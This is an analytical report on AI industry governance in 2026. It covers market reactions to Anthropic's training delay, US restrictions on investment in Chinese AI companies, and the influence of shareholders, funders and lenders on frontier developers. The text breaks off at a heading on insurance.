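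As a step against recursive self-improvement, Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that period, Anthropic will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety researchers can use it immediately. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that he presented Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

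Amodei described the delay's effect as a loss of lead over competitors, and the reports of his essay give no dollar figure. He called six weeks substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay could use up almost half of it.

The delay has a smaller effect on Anthropic's overall pace. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Losing six weeks of 52 would reduce a year's progress by at most 12%, so the company would still be moving almost 1.8 times as fast as before.

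### Whether Anthropic also held back releases

News reports disagreed about whether Anthropic had paused releases as well as training. The Associated Press described only the training delay. The headline of HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* said the new Claude would come out in January, which confuses the start of pretraining with a launch. A CNN report carried by Scripps News said Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* referred only to "some model launches".

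These accounts are consistent if Amodei announced two separate measures. The training delay has a provisional end in January. The hold on releases has no published end date and lasts until Anthropic can better detect misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog post that is hostile but gives the fullest list of the measures. The hold applies to the general release of new frontier models, so customers kept access to existing ones, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had launched three weeks earlier. Anthropic had restricted Mythos to approved organisations.

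The release hold could cost more than the training delay, since a finished model could earn money immediately. Investors reacted to both measures together on 30 November, so the share price can't show what they thought of the training delay alone.

### What investors already knew

Anthropic had already disclosed part of the announcement in its S-1 of 26 October, where it wrote that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model to strengthen its protection against theft of the weights. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that the delay was longer than a month and that Anthropic had warned such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) repeated this on the day of the listing.

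Freedom Bunker treats this as the same delay that Amodei described in November. If it is, buyers in the IPO could have read about the delay before they paid more than the proposed price. That may be better evidence of investors' tolerance than one day's trading, since these buyers were investing new money. But the delay was one item in about 94 pages of risks, and some buyers may have missed it or assumed it was over.

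A social media user quoted by Freedom Bunker claimed that Anthropic had missed its schedule by six weeks and presented the delay as restraint. Outsiders can't rule that out, but Anthropic had given security as its reason a month before the essay, in a disclosure that exposes it to lawsuits if it misleads investors. The delay also went further than Anthropic's stated plans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the filing that the company would not slow down on its own.

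### Measuring the reaction with an event study

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news changed a share price. They predict how the share would have moved without the news, based on how it usually moves with the market, and subtract this from the actual change:

*A* = *R* − (*α* + *βM*)

*R* is the share's return that day and *M* is the market's. *α* is the share's usual daily drift, and *β* is how strongly it moves with the market. A share with a *β* of 2 typically rises 2% when the market rises 1%. The abnormal return, *A*, is what remains of *R* after subtracting *α* and *β* times *M*. If it is much larger than the share's ordinary daily movements, the news is a plausible cause.

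On 30 November Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.86%, to $106.45. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reported gains of 1.45% for the Nasdaq Composite and 0.64% for the S&P 500. Chip shares rose too. Economists usually estimate *α* and *β* from 100 or more earlier trading days, but Anthropic had only five daily returns since its first close. If *α* is zero and *β* is 1, the abnormal return against the Nasdaq is 14.4%. If *β* is 2, it is 13.0%, so the market explains little of the rise in either case.

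The share's ordinary movements matter more. It lost about 15% over the four sessions after its first close, then gained 11% on 27 November, the last session before the essay. If the loss was spread evenly over the four days, the typical daily movement (the root mean square) was about 6%, and uneven losses would make it larger. The abnormal return was therefore at most 2.4 times a typical movement. With a long price history, a ratio above about 2 is statistically significant. With only five earlier returns, the threshold is about 2.6, so the rise falls just short of significance.

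This test also could not have detected the likely cost of a short delay. In the earlier runway calculation, the lost revenue was $9.6 billion over a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's market value of about $1.2 trillion before the announcement. An effect that small could not be distinguished from other movements in a share price that moves by 6% a day. The 14% rise does make it unlikely that investors were alarmed, since other news would then have had to raise the price by even more.

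An event study works best when a company has only one piece of news on the day. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investors' website, lists three other developments that Monday. The index provider MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes, which makes index funds buy the shares. An analyst at GF Securities forecast continued strong revenue growth. Anthropic also published research showing that AI was making progress on the mathematics behind modern encryption.

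The timing of the gain within the day doesn't distinguish between these causes. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay at around the time trading opened in New York. HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, gives a price of $99 at one point that day, up 8%, so about half of the final gain came later. Investors may have needed time to digest an essay of more than 4,000 words, or they may have been responding to something else.

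The shares kept rising for the rest of the week.

| Date | Closing price | Daily change | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November | $91.88 | +11.0% | |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% | The delay, index inclusion, encryption research |
| 1 December | $110.76 | +4.1% | |
| 2 December | $111.78 | +0.9% | US government urges a faster move to new encryption |
| 3 December | $121.04 | +8.3% | Large technology companies back the new standards |
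| 4 December | $126.00 | +4.1% | Report that OpenAI missed revenue targets |

Anthropic's shares rose 31.7% between the Friday before Amodei's essay and the close on 3 December, compared with 3.3% for the Nasdaq-100, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Surged This Week* (2026). The article credits the encryption research and favourable coverage from analysts, and does not mention the delay. The rise becomes harder to attribute to the essay as the period gets longer.

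### Possible reasons for the rise

Anthropic's caution should not have added about $190 billion to the company's value in one day, because share prices respond mainly to what investors did not expect, and this caution was already familiar. Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, and when he opened trading on 19 November he promised that the company would not "bend to either business or political pressure". Investors may still have approved of the caution, since a stolen model or a serious accident could cost Anthropic far more than six weeks of growth, and advocacy groups are already suing it and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm.

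A second possibility is that investors took the announcement as a sign of technical strength. *Anthropic Aktie* interprets the reaction this way, though it names no investor who said so. Holding back a model because people might misuse it implies that the model is very capable. Amodei wrote that AI might soon be able to build its own successors, and Freedom Bunker relays claims that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far beyond anything they were selling. The encryption research also suggested strong capabilities, and the price jumped again on Thursday when encryption was back in the news. This explanation fits the week's events better than approval of caution does, but it would mean that investors were rewarding Anthropic for the capabilities it wanted to control.

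Lower spending can explain very little of the day's increase in market value. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion under its contracts over twelve months, or about $8 billion for six weeks. Even if it had avoided paying that $8 billion, the saving would have been about 4% of the increase. But it still had to pay for the computing it had reserved.

Some investors may have hoped for regulation that protects the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that rules suited to developers with large legal teams would let incumbents keep others out. But Amodei proposed exempting smaller companies and applying the rules only to frontier developers. His proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would be expensive for whichever US laboratory was ahead, and it would not bind Chinese ones. Investors had little reason to expect such a law soon, since in September President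 Trump had dismissed the calls for a slower pace.

The small number of shares on the market probably exaggerated the effect of investors' opinions on the price. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares in the IPO, about 8.5% of its total, and many earlier shareholders cannot sell until later. Almost 380 million shares changed hands on 30 November, a third of the number sold in the IPO. With so few shares available, investors who had received none in the IPO could push the price up quickly, as sellers had pushed it down the week before. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not yet reported quarterly results as a listed company, and that the rally therefore rested largely on speculation.

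The most likely explanation seems to be a mixture of good technical news, index fund purchases and a scarce, volatile share. The delay may have helped, because it did not worry investors enough to outweigh the other news. Little evidence supports the stronger claim that investors rewarded Anthropic for slowing down.

### Suppliers in September and Anthropic in November

Shares in Nvidia, AMD and Intel fell by 3–6% on 14 September after Amodei and Altman supported a slower pace, whereas Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its own delay. Investors were responding to different proposals, so the two reactions are compatible.

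The two executives' calls in September concerned the whole industry, so chipmakers could not have made up the lost sales by turning to other developers. In November one company, Anthropic, postponed one training run and kept its contracts, so suppliers lost no orders. This is consistent with the rise in chip shares that day. Anthropic was not yet listed in September, so nobody knows how its shares would have moved after the earlier calls.

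A slowdown also affects developers and their suppliers differently, because what a developer spends on computing is revenue for its supplier. If developers all agreed to buy less, each might save money without losing ground to the others, but the suppliers' sales would fall. Gavin Ezekowitz, an investor quoted by Moran, thought the market was moving on from "investment in compute at any cost" and that investors would now judge companies by what they achieved with their computing. He was explaining the weakness in chip shares before Anthropic's listing, not the September fall, but investors who judge companies this way would be harder on chipmakers than on a developer with growing revenue.

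The trading on 4 December is a better comparison because both groups responded to the same news. Shares in Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft fell on the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI had missed revenue targets, while Anthropic's shares reached a record high. OpenAI's suppliers could lose business if it ran short of money, while Anthropic could win OpenAI's customers.

### What a longer delay would test

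Anthropic had received the IPO proceeds before Amodei published the essay, and shareholders who disliked the delay could neither take the money back nor outvote the founders. Their main recourse was to sell their shares, but a low share price matters less to a company that has no plans to issue more. According to The Irish Times, Anthropic indicated that the IPO would probably be its last sale of equity for the foreseeable future. Under the assumptions used earlier, the proceeds extend the time it could pay its bills without any revenue from 15 months to about two years.

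A simple calculation shows how a longer delay could affect Anthropic's value. Suppose a delay postpones all of the company's future profits without reducing them, and investors require a return of 15% a year. A delay of *d* years then multiplies the company's value by 1.15⁻ᵈ. The amounts below start from the market value on 4 December, which *Anthropic Aktie* puts at $1.66 trillion.

| Length of delay | Loss of value | Amount ($ billion) |
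|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.6% | 27 |
| Six months | 6.7% | 112 |
| One year | 13.0% | 216 |

Even a year's delay would cost shareholders a smaller percentage than they gained on 30 November. This calculation leaves out computing bills due during the delay and, more seriously, customers who leave for good. Six weeks is shorter than the lead Amodei describes, but six months could exceed it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so customers would not have to wait long for an alternative. Losing them would permanently reduce profits, and investors have not yet had to price that risk.

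Employees would also have more at stake in a longer delay. They and other early shareholders will be able to sell in stages around Anthropic's first earnings reports. Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst quoted by The National, said the first year would "test the price". If the share price fell during an extended delay, Anthropic could lose some of the researchers it needed for its safety work.

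Amodei's January deadline may provide a better test. By mid-January the shares will have traded for nearly 40 sessions, enough for a rough estimate of their normal movements. An extension would also be less expected than the original delay, especially if Anthropic gave no new end date.

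## US limits on investment in Chinese AI companies

Since January 2025, the US government has barred Americans from buying private stakes in Chinese companies that train very large models or build AI for military use. In October 2026, it proposed extending the ban to nearly every Chinese AI company.

### What the rules forbid

President Biden began the programme with Executive Order 14105 on 9 August 2023. He declared a national emergency over Chinese advances in chips, quantum technology and AI that could serve the military or the intelligence services, and told the US Department of the Treasury to restrict US investment in those technologies. The Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) took effect on 2 January 2025. The regulation binds US citizens, permanent residents and companies, and covers share purchases,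 loans that convert into shares, joint ventures and new operations in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. It doesn't cover ordinary loans unless the lender gets an owner's rights, such as a share of profits or the power to appoint directors.

The regulation's criteria for AI are a system's purpose and the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The last column of the table shows the October 2026 proposal.

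| What the Chinese company develops | Since January 2025 | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Banned | Banned |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned | Banned |
| AI solely or deliberately for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Banned | Banned |
| Any other model trained with more than 10²³ operations | Allowed with notice | Banned |
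| AI intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots | Allowed with notice | Banned |
| Other AI systems | Allowed | Banned |

Under the widest exception, Americans may still buy shares that trade on a stock exchange. They may also put up to $2 million into a foreign venture fund as passive investors, or more if the fund promises by contract not to use their money for restricted deals. These exceptions do not apply to an investor who gets rights beyond a minority shareholder's usual protections. The Treasury can also exempt a deal that it considers in the national interest.

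The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program*. The Treasury can also force an investor to sell. For deliberate violations, the regulation, as posted on CustomsMobile, provides for fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

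Congress gave the programme its own legal basis in the COINS Act of 18 December 2025, so it no longer rests only on the president's emergency powers. As Mondaq's *COINS Act Codifies And Expands Outbound Investment Rules* explains, the act extends the programme to more countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to more technologies, including supercomputing and hypersonic systems. Latham & Watkins point out that the act also lets the president sanction some Chinese defence and surveillance companies. The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to write new regulations, and the existing ones apply until then.

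The Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026. It calls AI "super intelligence", but the term covers any generative system and any application that runs on one (Holland & Knight, *No Quantum Of Solace*, 2026). The Treasury wants to drop the compute thresholds because developers now also improve models through synthetic data and new post-training methods, according to The National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI*. The exception for listed shares would stay, so the ban would mainly affect private investments and those that carry governance rights (K&L Gates, *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions*, 2026). Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) adds that the ban would not apply to past deals.

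### One investment under the rules

Suppose a US venture fund had bought $20 million of shares in DeepSeek in early 2025. DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, was not selling any at the time, but it published enough about its V3 model to estimate the training compute. A common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) that are active for each piece of text, and *D* is the number of pieces, or tokens, in the training data. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

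6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

That is 33 times the threshold for giving notice, but a third of the threshold for a ban. The fund could have bought the shares legally as long as it told the Treasury within 30 days of closing. If it hadn't, it could have faced a penalty of up to $40 million.

The answer changes if DeepSeek intended its models for military or intelligence use and the fund knew this or could have found out through reasonable inquiry. In June 2025 Reuters quoted a US official accusing DeepSeek of helping China's military, so a careful fund might have stayed away. A model trained with four times V3's compute would also have put DeepSeek over the limit. Under the proposal, the investment would be illegal whatever the model's size or purpose, but the fund could buy the company's shares once they traded on an exchange.

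### Enforcement so far

The Treasury began questioning investors within months. Torres Trade Law's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started; Treasury Contacting U.S. Investors* (2025) reports that the Treasury contacted Benchmark, a Silicon Valley firm that had led a $75 million round in Manus, a maker of AI agents. *Treasury's Latest Moves*, published by Mondaq, describes two difficulties with the case. Manus may only have built products on other companies' models, and it was unclear whether the company counted as Chinese, since its parent was registered in the Cayman Islands and its staff worked in four countries. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore later that year.

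The first penalty was for a much smaller deal. In April 2025 a Chinese fund owned by the US company Amidi invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a robotics company in Shanghai, and Amidi did not report it. The Treasury fined Amidi $200,000, more than twice the value of the investment and about half the legal maximum. The National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* notes that nothing in the announcement suggested the investment itself was illegal. Amidi probably had to report the investment because Noematrix makes AI for controlling robots, according to The Legal 500's *Treasury's First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026).

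The National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the Treasury had received roughly 100 notifications after about 21 months. That is about 57 a year, compared with the 318 the Treasury had used to estimate the cost of compliance. The difference doesn't show how many deals the rules prevented, because the Treasury chose 318 as a theoretical maximum and investors who abandon a banned deal have nothing to report.

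### What happened to funding

Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that US investors took part in 401 investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, about 17% of the total. These deals were worth $40.2 billion, or 37% of all the money Chinese AI companies raised in that period, but this includes what Chinese and other investors put into the same rounds.

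Most of the decline came before the rules. US venture investment in China fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022 and $1.2 billion in roughly the first seven months of 2023, according to PitchBook figures that Reuters published when Biden signed his order. These figures cover all industries, but they suggest that Beijing's crackdown on its technology companies, a weaker economy and political tension had already driven many American investors away. Some may also have left because they expected restrictions, so the order could have had an effect before Biden signed it.

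Chinese laboratories have since found money from at least three other sources. The state created a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) in January 2025. Large Chinese companies such as Tencent and Alibaba invested in laboratories whose models they could use. In January 2026, the developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong and each raised more than $500 million. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund was among MiniMax's main investors, so some of the replacement money came from abroad.

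The Hong Kong listings also gave Americans a legal way to invest again. The US government had put Zhipu on its export blacklist in January 2025, which made it illegal for Americans to invest privately in its AI work. After the listing, the investment rules no longer stopped them from buying its shares. Buying shares from another shareholder gives Zhipu no cash, but American demand can support the share price and make it cheaper for the company to issue more shares later.

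### Who pays for DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and took no outside money until 2026. Its rise to prominence therefore cannot have depended on American investors, and the US rules did not block any funding it was seeking at the time.

DeepSeek raised more than $7.4 billion in June 2026 at a valuation above $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which relays a Reuters report that Reuters could not independently verify. Liang reportedly supplied about $3 billion himself, or 40% of the round. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, names Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the top backers. Most investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and no right to sell for five years. China's state AI fund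 was the exception. It invested directly in DeepSeek, kept its voting rights and could sell at any time.

In the autumn, DeepSeek sought about 50 billion yuan in a larger round and was close to securing at least 80 billion, or $12 billion, Bloomberg reported on 6 October in The Business Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least US$12 billion in Tencent-backed funding*. Tencent and CATL had again promised some of the largest sums, and the total could approach 100 billion yuan. The terms could still change, and Reuters could not verify this report either (Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026)), so the $12 billion is best treated as a reported commitment rather than money DeepSeek has received.

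DeepSeek had briefly suspended this round after remarks on US–Chinese competition, attributed to Liang, spread on social media. Investors stayed interested, although Liang had also told them that his priority was advancing the technology rather than making money. Like the backers of Thinking Machines Lab, they accepted very little control in exchange for a stake in a laboratory they admired.

DeepSeek shows that Chinese investors can fund a leading laboratory, but it is less useful for judging weaker laboratories. Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI said in early 2025 that it would stop training the largest models and leave them to richer companies. American venture investors had mostly backed young companies, so the US limits probably did the most harm to start-ups that Tencent and the state overlooked. Nobody has a list of these start-ups or of the research teams that US investors refused.

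### Missing capital or missing chips

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. Amodei's estimate in November was similar. Neither estimate shows that the investment rules slowed China. Epoch AI's average includes time before the rules took effect, and the US has also restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

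DeepSeek's history helps separate the effects of the investment limits from those of the chip controls, because it faced the chip controls for years without seeking outside investors. Its chief executive, Liang, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Two years later, he spoke of relying on Nvidia's chips and of China's persistent lag in AI, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, as cited by The Business Times. Liang may prefer to blame a foreign government for DeepSeek's falling behind, but investors offered the company more money than it had asked for, which supports his account.

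A simple model shows how the two limits interact. If a laboratory has *M* dollars for chips, each chip costs *P* with its share of the data centre, and suppliers can deliver at most *Q* of them, it can buy

min(*M*/*P*, *Q*).

DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 of Huawei's best AI chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. If, for illustration, Huawei could supply only 160,000 and each cost $40,000 installed, they would cost $6.4 billion in total. If DeepSeek had $12 billion to spend on them, it could lose $5.6 billion and still buy them all. If Huawei could instead deliver 400,000, the $12 billion would buy only 300,000, and every $1 billion withheld would mean 25,000 fewer chips.

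On these assumptions, limits on investment have little effect while chips are scarce, and matter more if Huawei expands production or the US relaxes its export controls. Chip controls can also make capital scarcer, because a laboratory that has to use more chips to train the same model, since each is weaker, needs more money.

DeepSeek still has far less money than its American rivals. Its two rounds would total about $19 billion, less than a sixth of what Anthropic raised in November. With unlimited money it might train larger models or hire more researchers, so a lack of capital may still slow it down. But the evidence that US law is to blame is weak, because DeepSeek set its own fundraising target below what Chinese investors were willing to invest.

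### The case for withholding investment

The Treasury's main argument concerns what it calls the intangible benefits that US investors bring along with cash, including prestige, help with management, contacts with skilled staff and other investors, and access to markets. If Chinese money replaces the cash but not this help, the rules could still slow a company down.

This is plausible for a start-up that wants foreign customers, such as Manus. DeepSeek seems to have needed little of it, since it recruited mostly in China and built its reputation by publishing its models. Some of the expertise also stayed in China when American firms withdrew. HSG, which invested in Manus before Benchmark did, was the Chinese arm of Sequoia Capital until the two separated amid pressure from Congress, and its partners kept their experience and contacts.

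The rules' low direct cost to investors, which the US Department of the Treasury put at $4–9 million a year, strengthens the case for them, though the estimate leaves out any profits investors miss. The government also learns from notifications which technologies Americans are funding. But the Treasury acknowledged that investors from other countries, including ones that are not US allies, might take the Americans' place, and said that this effect was particularly difficult to quantify. At DeepSeek, the only outside investor reported to have voting rights is a Chinese state fund. The US rules make it harder for an American shareholder to gain a say in how fast such a company moves, though they did not cause DeepSeek's arrangement.

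The current thresholds give Chinese laboratories that want American investment a reason to keep their training runs below 10²⁵ operations, although no laboratory is known to have done so for that reason. The proposed ban would remove this incentive, because a company that trained a model of any size would lose access to American investors.

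## Shareholders, lenders and investors as a means of governing AI development

The US government can ban an investment in a Chinese laboratory regardless of what the investor wants. A pension fund or bank that wants an American developer to be more careful can only vote its shares, attach conditions to new funding, write terms into a loan, or refuse to invest.

### Votes on AI at the large technology companies

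In the US, a shareholder who has held enough shares for long enough can put a proposal to a listed company's annual meeting. Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires the company to include it in its voting papers. Most proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore them even if they pass.

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together faced at least ten AI proposals in 2026, more than in any earlier year, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Average support fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The table shows some of the main votes, and its last column excludes the Class B shares held by founders and other insiders, which carry ten votes each.

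| Company | What the proposal asked for | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 without Class B (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.3% | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet | Audit committee to oversee AI | | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 9.9% | 10.1% | 32.6% |
| Meta | Data protection review of AI chatbots | | 6.6% | 21.2% |
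| Amazon | Report on data centres and climate targets | 20.1% | 18.4% | No Class B shares |
| Microsoft | Report on customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | Over 26% | Vote due 8 December | No Class B shares |

Neither Alphabet nor Meta publishes results by share class. The estimates for Alphabet come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which assumes that every Class B share voted with the board. If *F* is the votes in favour, *T* all votes cast and *B* the number of Class B shares, then

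outside support = *F* ÷ (*T* − 10*B*).

Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the figures needed to do the same for Meta. The data proposal received 503.7 million of 4,968.7 million votes, and 342.3 million Class B shares took part:

503.7 ÷ (4,968.7 − 3,423) = 32.6%.

On these estimates, the AI proposals at Alphabet and Meta would have failed even without the founders' votes. Proposals to give every share one vote would have passed without those votes, with about 96% support at Alphabet and 85% at Meta. Outside shareholders want more power over these companies, but most have not supported the AI proposals.

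None of the proposals in the table asked a company to slow down. A proposal to halt a particular training run would also face a legal obstacle, because Rule 14a-8 lets companies exclude proposals about their ordinary business operations. The proposal for Alphabet's audit committee came closest to changing who supervises AI. Alphabet opposed it, pointing to the Risk and Compliance Committee it had created in October 2025. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the proposal with prompting Alphabet to create that committee, though the committee met only once in 2025.

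A proposal for a workers' advisory council on AI at Amazon won 0.001% of the vote, probably because most shareholders never saw it. Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon Com Inc* lists four shareholder proposals on the ballot, none of them for the council, while Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* counts five at the meeting. Someone probably raised the council proposal from the floor, after nearly everyone had voted in advance. This explanation is simpler than Glass Lewis's, which treats the vote as a sign that investors don't want to overrule boards.

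Support was higher for proposals that concerned identifiable victims. The one at Microsoft was about whether customers such as armed forces were using the company's technology to violate human rights. Investor Advocates for Social Justice, one of the filers, urged shareholders to support it again in *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), and reported that 56% of non-insider investors at the data company Palantir voted for a human rights assessment. These proposals concerned how customers use AI, so the votes are weak evidence of whether shareholders would support slower development.

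Companies are also finding it easier to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. The SEC's staff used to advise whether a company could exclude a proposal, but largely stopped doing so for the 2026 season. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that submissions fell from 951 to about 789. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and four still went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Some investors responded by campaigning against Patricia Stonesifer, a director on the committee they held responsible, but shareholders elected all of the board's nominees.

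In September 2026 the SEC went further and proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, arguing that it had never had the authority to make the rule. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* explains that shareholders without rights under state law or a company's own rules would then have to prepare and send out voting papers themselves. Most of the religious orders and small funds behind recent proposals probably could not afford to do this, though large funds could. Microsoft agreed to keep the current rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

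### A seat on OpenAI's board

A funder usually has the most influence before it pays. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that he and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. After Elon Musk left the board in 2018, Karnofsky was one of only four directors.

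Open Philanthropy's grant was more than a fifth of all the cash donations OpenAI ever reported. But $10 million a year was only about 7% of the $150 million that Brockman thought OpenAI might need in 2018, so Open Philanthropy could not have slowed OpenAI much by threatening to stop paying. Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI mainly gained the approval of a foundation known for its concern about AI risk. A contributor to a forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, supported part of this argument, recalling that Altman had welcomed the foundation's involvement but had not needed the grant to avoid a worse deal elsewhere.

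The same contributor said that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, and that it is hard to show what any single director changes. OpenAI created its capped-profit company and accepted Microsoft's first $1 billion while he was on the board. He left in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and later voted to dismiss Altman. The grant may therefore have indirectly influenced that decision, although the foundation did not control her vote.

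### Investment conditions that reward growth

Recent investors have put in far more money and asked for different things. Amazon will provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in $5 billion tranches, each due when Anthropic reaches a certain amount of computing capacity, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Mint says Amazon had already invested $13 billion and could invest another $20 billion, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports $18 billion invested and $15 billion to come. Both total $33 billion, so Amazon had probably already paid $5 billion of the $20 billion.

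Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets.

| Funder and developer | Condition | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, 2017 | Seat on the board | Attention to safety |
| SoftBank and OpenAI, 2025 | New rules for sharing profits | Neither speed nor safety |
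| Amazon and OpenAI, 2026 | Reportedly a stock market listing or AGI | Listing soon or reaching AGI |
| Amazon and Anthropic, 2026 | Computing capacity | Building quickly |
| Google and Anthropic, 2026 | Revenue, if Google chooses | Selling quickly |

Anthropic could meet a capacity milestone during a training pause if it kept installing chips. Revenue targets are more sensitive to delay. In the earlier runway calculation, a six-week delay reduced Anthropic's revenue over a year by about 9%. If Google had set its target at the revenue expected without a delay, losing $9.6 billion in sales could put another $30 billion of funding at risk.

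After its IPO, Anthropic had about $230 billion and could manage without either investor's conditional money. OpenAI was burning cash much faster, so it had more reason to care about the $35 billion that Amazon had made conditional.

None of these recent conditions rewards a developer for being careful. An investor could write one that did, for example by releasing a tranche only after outside evaluators had approved a model's safeguards. But the cloud companies also have a reason to stay out of such decisions, because regulators are more likely to treat an investment as a takeover if it brings control. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Amazon has no director or observer on the board. Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

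### Loans and credit ratings

Lenders have a stronger financial reason than shareholders to prefer caution, because they gain nothing beyond their interest if a developer succeeds. At 9% interest, a one-year loan loses money on average if the chance of losing everything is above 8.3%, because

0.917 × 1.09 ≈ 1.

However, a lender loses money only if the borrower cannot repay. A developer could harm many people and still be able to repay its loans, and after an existential catastrophe there would be no lenders left to collect the debt.

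Loan covenants commonly require a company to keep a minimum amount of cash or limit its other debts. These terms can make it harder to pause development, since a company that stops growing is more likely to break them. A lender could instead require safety tests before each large training run, but no published loan to a frontier developer is known to include such a term.

Some lenders have little reason to ask about model training. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) describes a planned $36 billion deal in which a separate company would borrow money to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would protect the lenders with the safest debt against a fall in the chips' resale value. Those lenders would depend on the rent, the chips and Broadcom's promise for repayment, whatever Anthropic did with its models.

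Rating agencies could lower a developer's credit rating for poor safety, which would make borrowing more expensive. Banks already offer other companies sustainability-linked loans, whose interest rates change slightly depending on results such as carbon emissions. On the $42 billion of Broadcom notes that Rijo describes, a change of 0.05 percentage points would be worth $21 million a year. Anthropic earned about nine times that much revenue every day in the third quarter. An interest rate discount for safety would have to be far larger than is usual in these loans to affect a decision about training.

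### Insurance and public filings

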